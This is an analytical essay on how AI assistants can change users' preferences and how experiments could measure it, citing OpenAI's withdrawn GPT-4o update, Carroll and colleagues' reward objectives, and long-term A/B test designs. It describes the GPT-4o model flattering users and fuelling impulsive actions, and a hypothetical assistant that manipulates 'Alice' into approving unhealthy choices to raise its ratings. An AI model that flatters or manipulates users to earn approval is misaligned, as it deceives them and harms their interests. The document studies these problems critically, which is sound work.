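
### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said the update also included better use of memory and fresher data, and that each change had looked beneficial by itself. In its early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

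Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests, including those on the model's behaviour, generally gave good results, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they had no test result to support this because none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite their concerns because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

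The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring that included user feedback, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. In the same statement, as reproduced in a thread on its user forum (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025), it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use changes over time.

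OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to give more weight to its testers' impressions. It said it would treat behaviour problems, including those involving personality and deception, as reasons to block a release even when user trials go well. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release, and to announce even small updates with their known limitations.

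This is the company's own account, and it includes no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up reward contributed. The trial also tested all the changes together. Users may have liked the fresher information or the improved memory and only tolerated the flattery, which would fit Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that extra sycophancy didn't make people like an assistant more. Either way, the model scored well overall in the trial, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

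### Sound uses of a satisfaction score

A company can still use ratings to compare two versions of a product. It can assign users to the versions at random, so that both groups start with similar standards, and ask everyone the same question a week later, including those who have stopped using the product. A difference in scores is then good evidence that users preferred one version during that week. It doesn't show that either version leaves them better off than they would be without the product, or that the preference will last.

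Surveys can also help a company decide how far to trust its engagement figures. Companies collect far fewer survey answers than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using the answers to check the clicks. If changes that lengthen sessions also tend to raise satisfaction, engagement is probably a fair guide for that kind of content. If such changes tend to lower satisfaction, the company should rely on engagement less. The check works best when the survey asks for a considered judgement, such as how much time people had wanted to spend. But Kleinberg and colleagues warn against making time users regret spending a target, because a company could reduce it to zero by driving everyone away.

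Low ratings are often more informative than high ones. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a company can read the complaints to find out what. But users can report only the problems they notice. When Awan and colleagues asked people what frustrated them most about AI assistants, 38 of 170 answers mentioned made-up facts and only 5 mentioned sycophancy. Sycophancy may bother people less, and it is also harder to detect. A user can look up a false citation, but she would have to ask the same question from the opposite side to find out whether an assistant agrees with her too readily.

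## Which preferences should count when the product has changed them?

Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well. She tells it to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, but later asks for fast food and tells it to forget the earlier instruction. Carroll and colleagues, who invented the case, note that it is already hard to say which request the assistant should follow. It becomes harder when they suppose that the company trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. In training, the assistant learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her, and she eats badly without guilt. She is now content and approves of what the assistant did, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

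A researcher who could prove that the assistant changed Alice's preferences would still have to decide whether the change counts for or against the assistant. The answer depends on whether the researcher judges the change by Alice's earlier preferences or her new ones.

### Eight objectives and where they fail

In Carroll and colleagues' formal model, a designer has to choose which version of a person's preferences to use when scoring each step. The paper compares eight choices using small invented cases, including one about Bob and conspiracy videos and one about Diana, a tired woman whom an AI trainer can nudge to exercise.

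| Objective | What it rewards | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step, as the person scores it at the time | It converts Bob, because the converted Bob enjoys the videos |
| Final reward | Every step, as the person scores it at the end | It converts Bob even if there is only one step |
| Initial reward | Every step, as the person would have scored it at the start | It encourages a therapy patient's unhealthy thinking if he endorsed it at the start |
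| Natural shifts reward | Each step, as the person would have scored it had the system never acted | It pushes a man into a career he will hate |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, but only from policies that leave the person's development as it would have been | It rules out a therapy chatbot that works by changing how patients think |
| Myopic reward | The next step only | It serves clickbait |
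| Privileged reward | Every step, as scored from one viewpoint that the designer considers correct | The designer may choose the wrong viewpoint |
| ParetoUD | Only policies that every possible version of the person rates at least as highly as doing nothing | It leaves Diana on the sofa, because the tired Diana objects |

Final reward is appealing because people are often better judges of an experience in hindsight. But it gives the system the most freedom to influence people, because the original person's scores don't count at all. After one step, Bob scores it at 10 if the system left him alone, but at 100 if it showed him a conspiracy video and converted him. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training assistants on human ratings resembles final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it. An answer can therefore earn a high rating by flattering the reader or hiding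 information.

Initial reward can still trap people in the preferences they started with, even though a system gains nothing from changing later scores that it ignores. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system shows him conspiracy videos forever and draws him back in if he loses interest. Asking him about his preferences again every few months may not help, because if the system has kept him in that state, he will ask for more of the same. In the paper's hypothetical version of the cooking game Overcooked, a player cares only about delivering finished dishes, but would come to enjoy handling onions if she tried it. A robot partner serving her initial tastes would stop her from picking up an onion, even when picking one up would raise their score.

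An assistant that maximizes initial reward can also destroy the preference it serves. Carroll and colleagues adapt the writer's curse from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In their version, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he won't pursue this without encouragement, which his assistant can supply. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life and scores it at −10 per step. The assistant keeps encouraging him because only the original Derek's scores count. Natural shifts reward leads to the same result, since Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant.

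Under final reward, the best plan is even stranger. The assistant keeps Derek writing until the last step and then stops, so that he becomes ambitious again in time to approve of the years he hated as a poet. Under real-time reward, the assistant correctly leaves Derek alone, but real-time reward fails in Bob's case.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, avoids all these harms by giving every version of the person a veto. (The name combines Pareto efficiency with "unambiguous desirability".) It still allows some influence. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, but every possible Taylor agrees that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career. With Bob and Diana, one version always objects to a change, so the system must do nothing.

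The paper's pessimistic conclusion follows from this pattern. If a designer scores everything from one viewpoint, the system will sacrifice the others to it. If the designer requires every action to be acceptable from every viewpoint, the system can do very little when the viewpoints conflict, which is when the designer needs guidance.

A compromise between the viewpoints doesn't solve the problem either. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, whose work Carroll and colleagues discuss, proposes taking a weighted average of what a person's different selves want. With Bob's scores, leaving him alone is the better option only if the original Bob gets more than about 65% of the weight. But Diana's scores are identical to Bob's, so any weights that favor keeping Bob away from the videos also favor leaving Diana on the sofa. Many people would want to protect Bob and nudge Diana, and no formula that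 uses only the scores can recommend both.

Weighted averages also assume that a score of 100 means the same to both Bobs. If the original Bob knew the average would go against him, he could score the videos at −1,000, and the converted Bob could respond with +1,000.

These cases prove that each objective can fail, but not that it fails often. Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers, and they admit that readers may disagree about which results are bad. They also note that people can help friends whose wishes change, even without a general theory of how to do it. A friend knows how the change came about and what it did to the person's life, and the formulas leave this information out.

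### Whether tastes change at all

Some economists would deny that Alice has two sets of preferences. In a 1993 paper, Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy treated advertising as adding to a product's value, much as butter adds to the value of bread. A person's underlying tastes stay the same, but running shoes are worth more to her with the advertisement than without it. On this view, the assistant sells Alice a burger with reassurance, and she enjoys the two together more than the burger alone.

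This removes the conflict between two judges, but it doesn't automatically favour the seller. Becker and Murphy allowed for advertisements that raise demand for a product even though people would pay to avoid them. The test is then whether Alice would have chosen the reassurance if someone had offered it to her separately, and her original instructions suggest she would have refused. The approach works less well when she can't foresee what the reassurance will do to her, because her willingness to pay for it is then weak evidence of its value.

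### Trusting the earlier self

The assistant had not yet influenced the earlier Alice, which gives her one clear advantage as a judge. She also foresaw the temptation and gave instructions for it. Trusting earlier preferences like hers protects people from a product that makes them easier to please.

But the earlier self may know too little to judge. As Hayek pointed out, people learn most of their wants, and a man who has never heard an opera can't say much about whether he should come to love it. If only his earlier preferences count, the thirty hours of opera he later enjoys are worth no more than he expected at the start. Most users' earlier preferences have also been shaped by similar products. Someone who tries an assistant after ten years of social media brings habits that other companies helped to form.

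### Trusting the later self

The later self has usually lived with both the old preferences and the new ones. Carroll and colleagues describe a test from L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein, who consider a nudge legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own later judgment. The opera lover's teacher passes this test, but so does Alice's assistant.

Someone may also approve of her later life because she has lost sight of the alternatives. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses adaptive preferences, which people form when they unintentionally come to want only what they can have. His title refers to the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Such adaptation could hide the damage a product does by weakening someone's alternatives. The woman who stopped ringing her sister might conclude after a year that she never got much out of the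 calls, and so report no loss if a researcher asked her.

Adaptation can also be good for people. A runner whose knee gives out, and who comes to love swimming, is better off than one who spends years missing the track. Elster distinguished unintended adaptation from deliberately training oneself to want what is possible. The swimmer may have done either, and it seems harsh to discount her pleasure because she didn't plan the change. Her case differs from the sisters' mainly in what closed off the alternative. An injury ended her running and nobody gained from it, whereas the assistant's deployer gains when a user stops calling her sister.

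Pettigrew replies to Paul and Sunstein by requiring that people approve of a nudge both before and after it. This rules out soothing Alice. It also rules out nudging Diana, who objects beforehand, so the requirement shares some of ParetoUD's caution.

### Trusting informed reflection

Another answer is to count the preferences Alice would have if she knew the facts and thought clearly. Philosophers have defined this standard so strictly that no company could get its users to meet it before asking for their opinion. Richard Brandt, whom Carroll and colleagues quote, described an ideal judge as "fully informed and vividly imaginative", impartial and calm, and Roderick Firth required omniscience.

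The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel developed a more workable version for people whose choices are inconsistent. The analyst first sets aside choices people made under unsuitable conditions, such as when they misunderstood their options. Among the remaining choices, one option counts as better than another only if people never pick the second when the first is available. If the assistant told Alice that fast food was harmless in her condition, the analyst could discard every choice she made while she believed it.

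The case is harder when the assistant tells Alice nothing false but leaves her less bothered. People are thought to judge better when calm, and Alice is calmer later, so an analyst could reasonably argue that fear distorted her first request. If both sets of choices count, they contradict each other and the method ranks neither life above the other. More information wouldn't necessarily resolve Derek's case either, because he may already know that he would hate being a poet and still want to be one.

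Another approach is to consider what people want to want. A smoker may crave a cigarette and wish that she didn't. Carroll and colleagues report that the economist David George proposed using these second-order preferences to judge changes in people's ordinary wants. This works as long as the two kinds of preference don't change together, but Alice's did, since she has stopped wishing that she wanted healthy food.

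*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI system should give more weight to people's later moral judgements if they changed their answers because they had thought over all the information, but should treat mere fluctuations as noise. So even a designer who trusts informed reflection has to understand what caused a preference to change.

### Judging the process

The remaining answer is to judge the influence itself instead of choosing which self's preferences should count. Alice might have ended up with the same preferences after talking to her doctor, and few people would then object to her ordering a burger. They object to what actually happened because the assistant influenced her feelings to improve its own results. This answer can also distinguish Bob from Diana because it uses information missing from their scores.

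Judging preferences by the process that formed them doesn't show whether people end up better off. A company could disclose everything and obtain consent for a product that wastes years of its users' lives. A lie that got a heavy smoker to quit would fail any test of process, even though he might be grateful for it. Such a test also depends on a sound account of what makes a process proper, and education is a hard case for that account.

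Schools, piano teachers and wine clubs deliberately change people's tastes. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, trace the practice to Aristotle, who thought moral education should shape desires through habit. They also cite public health campaigns against smoking, which try to change what people want. A test that ruled out all of these influences would be useless, so the test has to distinguish them from what happened to Alice.

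Consent is one reason to count a changed preference, though it isn't always necessary. An adult who joins a wine club has agreed to let it change her palate. Children don't consent to school, yet few people distrust their love of reading for that reason. Consent is also hard to give when the change would alter the person evaluating it, and Paul has argued that people have no rational basis for such decisions. Nor can a company assume that its users have agreed. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users, because they wanted to decide for themselves or feared bias, and the other 82% would not necessarily welcome it.

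Openness is a better test. Influence is suspect if it stops working or becomes unacceptable once people know about it. A piano teacher can tell a pupil that scales will stop feeling like a chore, and the pupil will carry on. If the assistant had told Alice that it was going to make her worry less about her health so that she would be more satisfied with it, she would probably have switched it off. But influence can be harmful even when it is open, as it is for smokers who know that cigarettes are addictive.

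Whether a person can still leave and change her mind is a better test of reversibility than whether the change itself can be undone. The second test gives the wrong answer about schools, since nobody can unlearn how to read. Ruan distinguishes satisfying a want that a system has induced from supporting a commitment that the person has reflected on and can revise. Learning to read makes a person better able to reflect on and revise her commitments. A product that leaves her without friends to turn to or the skill to manage alone makes her less able to do so, even if she can easily delete the app.

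Who benefits from the change matters less directly. Piano teachers charge for lessons, and a wine merchant who teaches customers to appreciate Burgundy will sell more of it. Still, a piano teacher has succeeded when the pupil can play without her, whereas a company that earns money from return visits may lose money if its users stop needing it. That incentive is a reason to look more closely at the changes such a company causes, but it doesn't by itself make them harmful.

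Two tests, openness and the ability to leave, separate most of these cases. Piano lessons and the wine club pass both. Alice's assistant fails on openness, and cigarettes and the lost sister fail on the ability to leave. Young children are an exception, because they can neither understand nor refuse what schools do to them. Parents and public authorities can inspect the curriculum and judge it on the children's behalf. Users of a personalised feed rarely have anyone to do this for them.

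### Endorsement as a constraint on the system

Kanwal and Tran try to build some of these ideas into the system's objective. Their workshop paper is a mathematical sketch without experiments. A system would maximise its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to limits on how it may change her. One limit is reflective endorsement, which they write as

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε.

Here τ is everything that happened over the period, including how her preferences developed, and θ_T stands for her preferences at the end. D is high if, by those final preferences, she would have preferred some readily available alternative. The tolerance ε is the most regret the designer will accept.

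Limiting regret works well for impulse purchases and late-night scrolling, which people enjoy at the time and regret later. It works less well for Alice, because the assistant has shaped the preferences she uses to judge the outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one assistant only orders the burgers she asks for. She keeps her old worries, rates her year 4, and thinks a healthier year would have been an 8, so her regret is 4. A second assistant orders the burgers and also soothes her worries. She rates that year 9 and the healthier one 6, so she has no regret. If the constraint allows regret of up to 1, it rules out the first assistant but permits the second, which avoided regret by changing her preferences.

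A system that has to avoid regret can therefore either serve people better or make them less inclined to regret. This argument is purely logical, so we can't infer from it how easily a real product could induce approval. The closest evidence is Sharma and colleagues' analysis of Claude conversations, in which users who had apparently adopted false beliefs gave more thumbs-up than average.

Kanwal and Tran don't rely on endorsement alone, but their other limits would only partly protect Alice. One restricts conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values. Soothing Alice would meet it, because it ends the conflict between her appetite and her concern for her health. Another forbids the system from adding to factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences. That would stop the assistant from playing down her illness, but not from making her care less about it.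 They also want a system that is unsure of someone's preferences to keep her options open, which would count against soothing Alice if it led her to give up on a healthier life for good.

The limit most likely to protect Alice caps the system's total influence on her preferences. At each time t, let Δ(t) be the distance between her expected preferences with the system and her expected preferences under a baseline. The sum of Δ(t) over the period must stay below a bound B, and no single Δ(t) may exceed a maximum δ. Because the baseline describes Alice without the soothing, the system can't meet this limit by making her approve of the soothing.

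However, the formula measures only the size of a change, so a superb teacher would use up the budget as fast as a manipulator would. Kanwal and Tran suggest adjusting the baseline to suit the setting, for example by comparing an educational system with a human tutor. They also accept that no intervention is a poor baseline for someone whose preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination. But choosing a baseline means deciding which changes are acceptable, which the constraint was supposed to settle.

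### Turning the answers into measurements

All four answers lead to something that a researcher could measure, at least roughly.

| Whose judgement, or what | Measurement | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier self | How well people's later use matches what they said they wanted before they started | Answers recorded before first use, and a rule for things people couldn't have foreseen |
| Later self | How many people would rather have spent the time differently | Answers long after use began, including from people who have left |
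| Informed reflection | What people choose when they understand the consequences and nothing is rushing them | Independent evidence about which conditions distort choices |
| Process | Whether people knew about the influence, could refuse it and can still manage without the product | Records of what the company trained and tested for, and checks on users' skills and alternatives |

The earlier self's judgement is the easiest to lose because nobody can collect it once the person has changed. Carroll and colleagues outline a partial substitute. A researcher could ask many people at different stages to rate the same outcomes, rather than follow one person over time, and use new users' answers to estimate what long-standing users once thought. This method assumes that people in the same state of mind rate outcomes alike and change in the same way. Its estimates would be misleading if people who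 stay with a product differed from the start from those who leave.

Regret surveys are the simplest way to consult the later self, and they can reveal harm that people recognise. Low regret is weaker evidence, because a product that induces approval would also produce it. The wording of a survey also affects the answers. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard its survival rate than when they heard the equivalent death rate. If such a small change in wording can alter a choice about medical treatment, a company that writes its own regret survey has considerable room to influence the result.

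Informed reflection is easier to study for a particular false belief than for a whole way of life. A researcher can correct a user's mistaken idea about crime on his street and see whether he still wants to check the news every night. Alice's loss of concern can't be corrected this way, because it isn't an error of fact.

Process measures don't rely on a changed person's judgment of the change, but they require company records that outsiders can seldom see. They are most useful when people's judgments before and after the change differ. If people wanted a change beforehand and are still glad of it a year later, there is little reason to count it against the product. If they objected beforehand and approve now, as Alice does, their present approval isn't enough to decide whether the change counts against the product, and a researcher has to find out what the product did to change their minds.

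## How can an experiment show that the product has moved demand?

Companies usually test a product change with an A/B test. They randomly give some users the existing version, A, and others the new version, B, and compare how the two groups behave. Because chance alone decides who gets which version, a difference in use too large to be luck must come from B.

But B can raise use in two ways. It may be more useful or more tempting each time someone opens it, and weeks of using it may also change the person. Suppose B is an assistant that ends every answer with an offer to do something more. Some of the extra messages are replies to today's offers and others come from a habit formed by last month's offers, and an A/B test measures the sum of the two.

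Most tests also end before users have had much time to change. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The participants said a typical test lasts three days to three months, and an earlier review of 13 organisations found that most tests last two weeks or less. The participants also said that on social media, a change in ranking takes about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its full size exponentially, a one-week test captures about 15% of it, a two-week test 28% and a three-month test 88%.

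Early reactions can also mislead. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a test in which Microsoft replaced the Outlook.com button on its news homepage with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, but the increase shrank rapidly from day to day. The researchers think people kept clicking because they expected the button to open Outlook.com, and stopped once they learned that it had changed. Microsoft ended the test early to avoid annoying its users.

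### Giving both groups the same version

Google's search advertising team wanted to know whether poor ads teach people to ignore ads. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* why running A/B tests for longer didn't answer the question. The direct effect of a new version on clicks was often much larger than the effect of changes in the users themselves. The direct effect also varied with the seasons and with other updates to the system, and even a small variation could hide the change in users.

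They added a final period in which both groups get the same version. The experiment starts with both groups on A, to check that they behave alike. One group then gets B for weeks or months while the other stays on A. Finally, both groups get A. Since everyone now sees the same version, any difference in behaviour between the groups must come from what they experienced before.

This design gives a result only after the treatment ends, which may be months later, so the team devised a second one that measures the change as it happens. One group gets B every day. Each day, the researchers also draw a new random sample from a large pool of users who almost always get A, and show that sample B for the day. Both groups see B that day, but only the first has had it for weeks. The difference between them shows how much long exposure has changed people by then.

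Google used these designs to study changes to the number and ranking of its ads, typically with about three months of treatment. People's willingness to click approached a new level roughly exponentially. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, conclude that seeing or clicking good ads made people more willing to click on later ones, while poor ads made them less willing. Google then cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, and the team reports that this benefited both users and the business.

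This is good evidence that a product can change how people respond to it. It doesn't show that their wants changed, because they may just have learned how useful the ads were. The experiment also has a practical weakness: Google identified users by cookies, small files that mark a browser, so people who deleted their cookies dropped out. The team argues that this can't easily explain the results, since there is no reason to expect ad quality to be related to which cookies survive.

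LinkedIn avoided the cookie problem by following members through their accounts. In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) varied how close together ads could appear. About a million members saw each fixed spacing, while members of a pool of about 50 million saw the test spacing only 0.42% of the time. After three months, members used to closely spaced ads clicked on them less than members who rarely saw that spacing. This change was much smaller than the immediate effect, but most of the long-term effects were still developing. Less active members changed the most, and a short test is most likely to miss them.

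### A gap of 6% that falls to 2%

Suppose a company tests a new version of an assistant, B, against the current version, A, for 12 weeks. People on A use it for an average of 100 minutes a week, and people on B for 106. Both groups then get A, and those who had B now use it for 102 minutes. The gap has fallen from 6% to 2%, so about a third of the effect has persisted in the users. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026) uses a similar measure of persistence, which runs from 0 (the effect disappears) to 1 (all of it remains).

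If the two parts of the effect add up, B itself contributes 4 minutes and the change in users contributes 2. The company can check this by also switching some people from A to B.

| Group | Minutes a week during weeks 1–12 | Minutes in the first week after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| A throughout | 100 | 100 |
| B, then A | 106 | 102 |
| A, then B | 100 | 104 |
| B throughout | 106 | 106 |

Among the people now on B, those who have had it all along use it 2 minutes more than the newcomers, the same gap as on A. If the newcomers had used B for only 101 minutes, long exposure would have raised demand for B by 5 minutes and demand for A by only 2. That could happen if people had come to want something that only B offers. The gap on A could even be negative if people who had got used to a warm assistant found the old one cold and used it less. An experiment that ended with everyone on A would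 then suggest that B had lowered demand, even though exposure to B had raised demand for B.

The estimate of a third is imprecise. If the 2% gap has a margin of error of 1.5 percentage points, the persistent share could be from 8% to 58%, even if the 6% is exactly right. It also depends on when the company measures. A gap that averages 2% over a month may have stayed at 2% or fallen from 4% to zero.

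### Other causes of a lasting gap

Two people using the same version of a product may still be shown different things. A recommender that has learned from 12 weeks of different clicks will keep showing them different items, and an assistant with memory will draw on different past conversations. The sleep reminders on the Chinese video app left a gap in use for weeks after the campaign ended, much as Google's treatments did. Hohnhold and colleagues attribute the gap at Google to changes in users, while Luo and colleagues attribute the gap on the video app mainly to the recommender updating. The timing of the gap alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

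Google's daily comparison has the same weakness in a product that personalises. The long-exposed users have had time to change, but B has also had time to adapt to them. *Causal Estimation of User Learning in Personalized Systems* (Munro, Jones and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem. As one solution, researchers can clear the profile or memory of a random half of each group when both groups move to the same version. If a 2% gap remains among people with cleared profiles, it can't come from the profiles. If the gap disappears, it probably came mostly from the stored data, although clearing a profile also makes the product worse for a while and may disrupt habits.

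Users store things too, such as the accounts that X's algorithm led people to follow in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues. They may also save templates, join groups or persuade a friend to sign up. These are real effects of the product and can raise demand for it, but they aren't changes in taste. Researchers who want to know what kind of change has occurred need to record them separately.

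The remaining gap may also reflect useful knowledge that people gained under B. A user who discovered under B that the assistant can check contracts will keep asking it to do so under A. To distinguish this knowledge from habit, researchers could teach everyone about the feature before the final period and see whether the gap closes.

### Holdouts, crossovers and gradual withdrawal

Some companies keep a small random group on the old version after they release the new one to everybody else. *KuaFu* (2026) reports that one company kept 5% of users off the KuaFu system, which summarises shoppers' past behaviour for a recommender, for ten months after its full release. Sales on the platform were 1.37% higher with the system than in this holdout group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.71% to 2.03%. Facebook began to keep 0.5% of its users free of ads in 2013, and the experiment was still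 running more than nine years later. Collis, in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, explains that platforms keep such groups to measure the combined long-term effect of many changes.

A long holdout sometimes reverses the result of a short test. Sigerson and colleagues describe a test in which Facebook turned off several ranking rules for some users, including those that push clickbait down the feed. After a month these users were more active than others and saw about 0.4% more items, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group.

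Most of the workshop's participants thought such reversals were rare and that published work exaggerates them because they are interesting. In an analysis of 200 Netflix tests, the company would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months in 95% of cases. Short tests therefore seem to be a reasonable guide to whether a change will raise later use. This is only weak reassurance about dependence, because a version that builds a habit would raise use both after two weeks and after a year, and so would count as a case in which the short test was right. Sigerson and colleagues also caution that systematic public evidence on long-run effects is scarce, largely because long experiments are expensive. The long experiments that companies do run are also unrepresentative, since teams usually stop ordinary tests early when the effects are very large.

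A holdout alone, like a short A/B test, cannot separate the effect of the new version from the effect of changes in its users. When the holdout ends and its members get the new version, the company can learn more by comparing them with people who have used it for months. This comparison takes almost no extra work, provided that the company keeps recording the two groups separately.

In a crossover experiment, each person uses both versions of the product, A and B, in random order. If people use A more after a period on B than they would have otherwise, B has probably left a habit. A third group should use A in both periods for comparison, because use may rise in the second period for an unrelated reason, such as the start of a school term. In medicine, researchers often leave a gap between two drugs so that the first can wear off. Here the researcher wants to measure the lingering effect,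 and a long gap would let it fade.

Gradual withdrawal reduces access in steps, for example from every day to three days a week, then one day, then none. It is most useful when compared with a group that loses access all at once. Sudden removal measures how much people currently rely on the product. A slower reduction gives them time to ring old friends or practise a task, so it can also show whether they are able to recover what they have lost.

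| Design | Sign of a habit | Sign of a weaker outside option | Sign of lost skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-running holdout | The gap in use grows, although the versions stay the same | People on the new version drop friends or other services that the holdout group keeps | They do worse than the holdout group when both work unaided |
| Crossover | People use A more after B than people who only had A | Contacts and services they dropped under B don't return under A | Their unaided work stays worse after they leave B |
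| Gradual withdrawal | The urge to use the product fades over several weeks | People with less access go without help instead of finding it elsewhere | Unaided work improves only after weeks of practice, or not at all |

None of these signs is conclusive alone. A gap may also grow because the recommender is learning, and people may drop a rival service because the new version is better.

### When the rest of the platform affects the test

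A recommender in a small test learns mostly from people outside it. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, define the resulting error as

Bias(ρ) = τ_exp(ρ) − τ*.

Here ρ is the share of users who get the new version, τ_exp(ρ) is the effect the test measures at that share, and τ* is the effect of giving everyone the new version instead of the old one. If a test on 2% of users finds a 1% increase in use and a full release would produce a 3% increase, the bias is −2 percentage points.

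Zheng and Zhao expect the bias to usually favour the existing version. The new version may depend on data that only its own choices would generate, on videos that need a large audience to catch on, or on creators who won't adapt to it until it reaches most of their viewers. They describe a new thumbnail format that made no significant difference in tests before each of two releases but increased the main measures of use afterwards. Changes to ranking also had larger effects after release than in testing. This evidence is weak because the paper gives no figures for either case and other things may have changed when the versions were released.

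A small test could miss much of a recommender's ability to form habits, because that ability may grow once the system trains on data from everyone. After release, a 5% holdout group uses the old version on a platform that has adapted to the new one, so the old version may look worse than it did when everyone had it.

Training each version only on data from its own group, with groups of equal size, would reduce the problem, but Zheng and Zhao warn that this can be very expensive. A cheaper check is to raise the new version's share of users in steps, including a period at 50%, and see whether the effect grows. A trial avoids most of this bias if the assistant's underlying model stays fixed and researchers control its memory.

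Users also affect one another. If B leads a woman to post more photographs, her friends on A have livelier feeds and may use the app more too. The gap between the groups then understates the effect of B. The error can be greatest when a product grows by making it hard to stay out. A parent in the control group still needs the app if all the other parents arrange lifts on it, so researchers can't detect that pressure by randomly assigning individuals. They have to assign whole school classes, workplaces or towns, which takes many more participants because people within each one resemble each other.

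### Losing the comparison group

Suppose 1,000 people get A and use it for 50 minutes a week, and another 1,000 get B. Of those given B, 200 dislike it and leave, and the other 800 use it for 60 minutes a week. Among the people who remain, B appears to have raised use by 20%. Across all 1,000 people given B, average use is 48 minutes, 4% lower than with A. Researchers should therefore count people who leave as zero minutes of use. They can't assign a zero for well-being or skill, so they have to keep contacting people who have left. Sadeghi and colleagues warn that the people exposed for longest are likely to be the most loyal users, whose reactions may not represent everyone's.

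The opposite problem arises when people refuse to go without the product. METR, an organisation that studies the abilities of AI systems, ran into this while measuring how AI tools affect software developers. Its first study, in early 2025, found that experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. A second study, which began in August 2025, covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Developers submitted tasks they planned to do, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI.

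METR found that more developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back some tasks for the same reason. Some were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Tasks took 18% less time with AI among developers from the first study and 4% less among new recruits, but both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. METR considers the estimates unreliable and thinks the true time savings are probably larger.

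Tasks that developers withhold from a study can change its result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 80% of the time on two of them and nothing on the other eight. Across all ten, AI would save 16% of his time. If he withholds those two tasks, the study will show no time saved.

The developers' reluctance doesn't prove dependence. METR attributes it mainly to higher expectations of how much AI would help, which may be correct, and METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The selection seems to have affected a minority of developers and tasks. One developer compared doing too much work the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, which could reflect a better tool, lost patience or lost skill. But this kind of selection is especially damaging to a study of dependence, because the people who rely most on AI are the least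 likely to accept a group without it.

METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, or fixed tasks that developers can't choose. Higher pay would keep more people in the comparison group, and the amount people demand for giving up a product can also be used as a measure. METR also considered assigning each developer to use AI for everything or nothing, which would prevent developers from picking tasks but put off even more of them.

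Even a perfect removal experiment can't turn users back into people who have never used the product. In the earlier example, taking the product away from Ana would show what her alternatives are worth now, but not what they would be worth if she had never used it. To estimate that, researchers need people who have not yet started, such as those on a waiting list or in a region where the company launches later. Once nearly everyone uses assistants, the few who don't will differ from the rest in many ways, so researchers won't be able to form a comparable group.

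### A minimum design for an assistant

A basic trial could recruit people who don't yet use an assistant regularly and randomly assign them to version A, version B or a waiting list. Twelve weeks is a sensible minimum before anyone switches groups. The month-long British trial by Kirk and colleagues showed that people will keep to such a schedule, but LinkedIn's effects were still developing after three months. The right trial length for assistants is unknown, and a habit may form much faster than a skill decays.

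After 12 weeks, half of each assistant group would switch to the other version for four weeks. This would create the four groups in the table above and let the researchers compare people new to each version with people who have used it longer. At the switch, the researchers would also clear the assistant's memory for a random half of each group. Everyone would then lose access, and the waiting list would remain without it until the last follow-up.

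| Stage | Weeks | What the researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Before access | 0 | Unaided performance, contact with other people, use of other services, and what people want from an assistant |
| First version | 1–12 | Use, including zeros for people who leave |
| Same or other version | 13–16 | Whether earlier exposure changes use of each version |
| After access ends | Next day and four weeks later | The same measures as at the start, plus any switch to a rival assistant |

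The researchers should publish the main outcomes and comparisons before the trial begins. If they test 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% threshold and the assistant affects none of them, they should expect one apparent effect by chance. One main outcome each for use, alternatives and skill would be enough, and they should label everything else exploratory.

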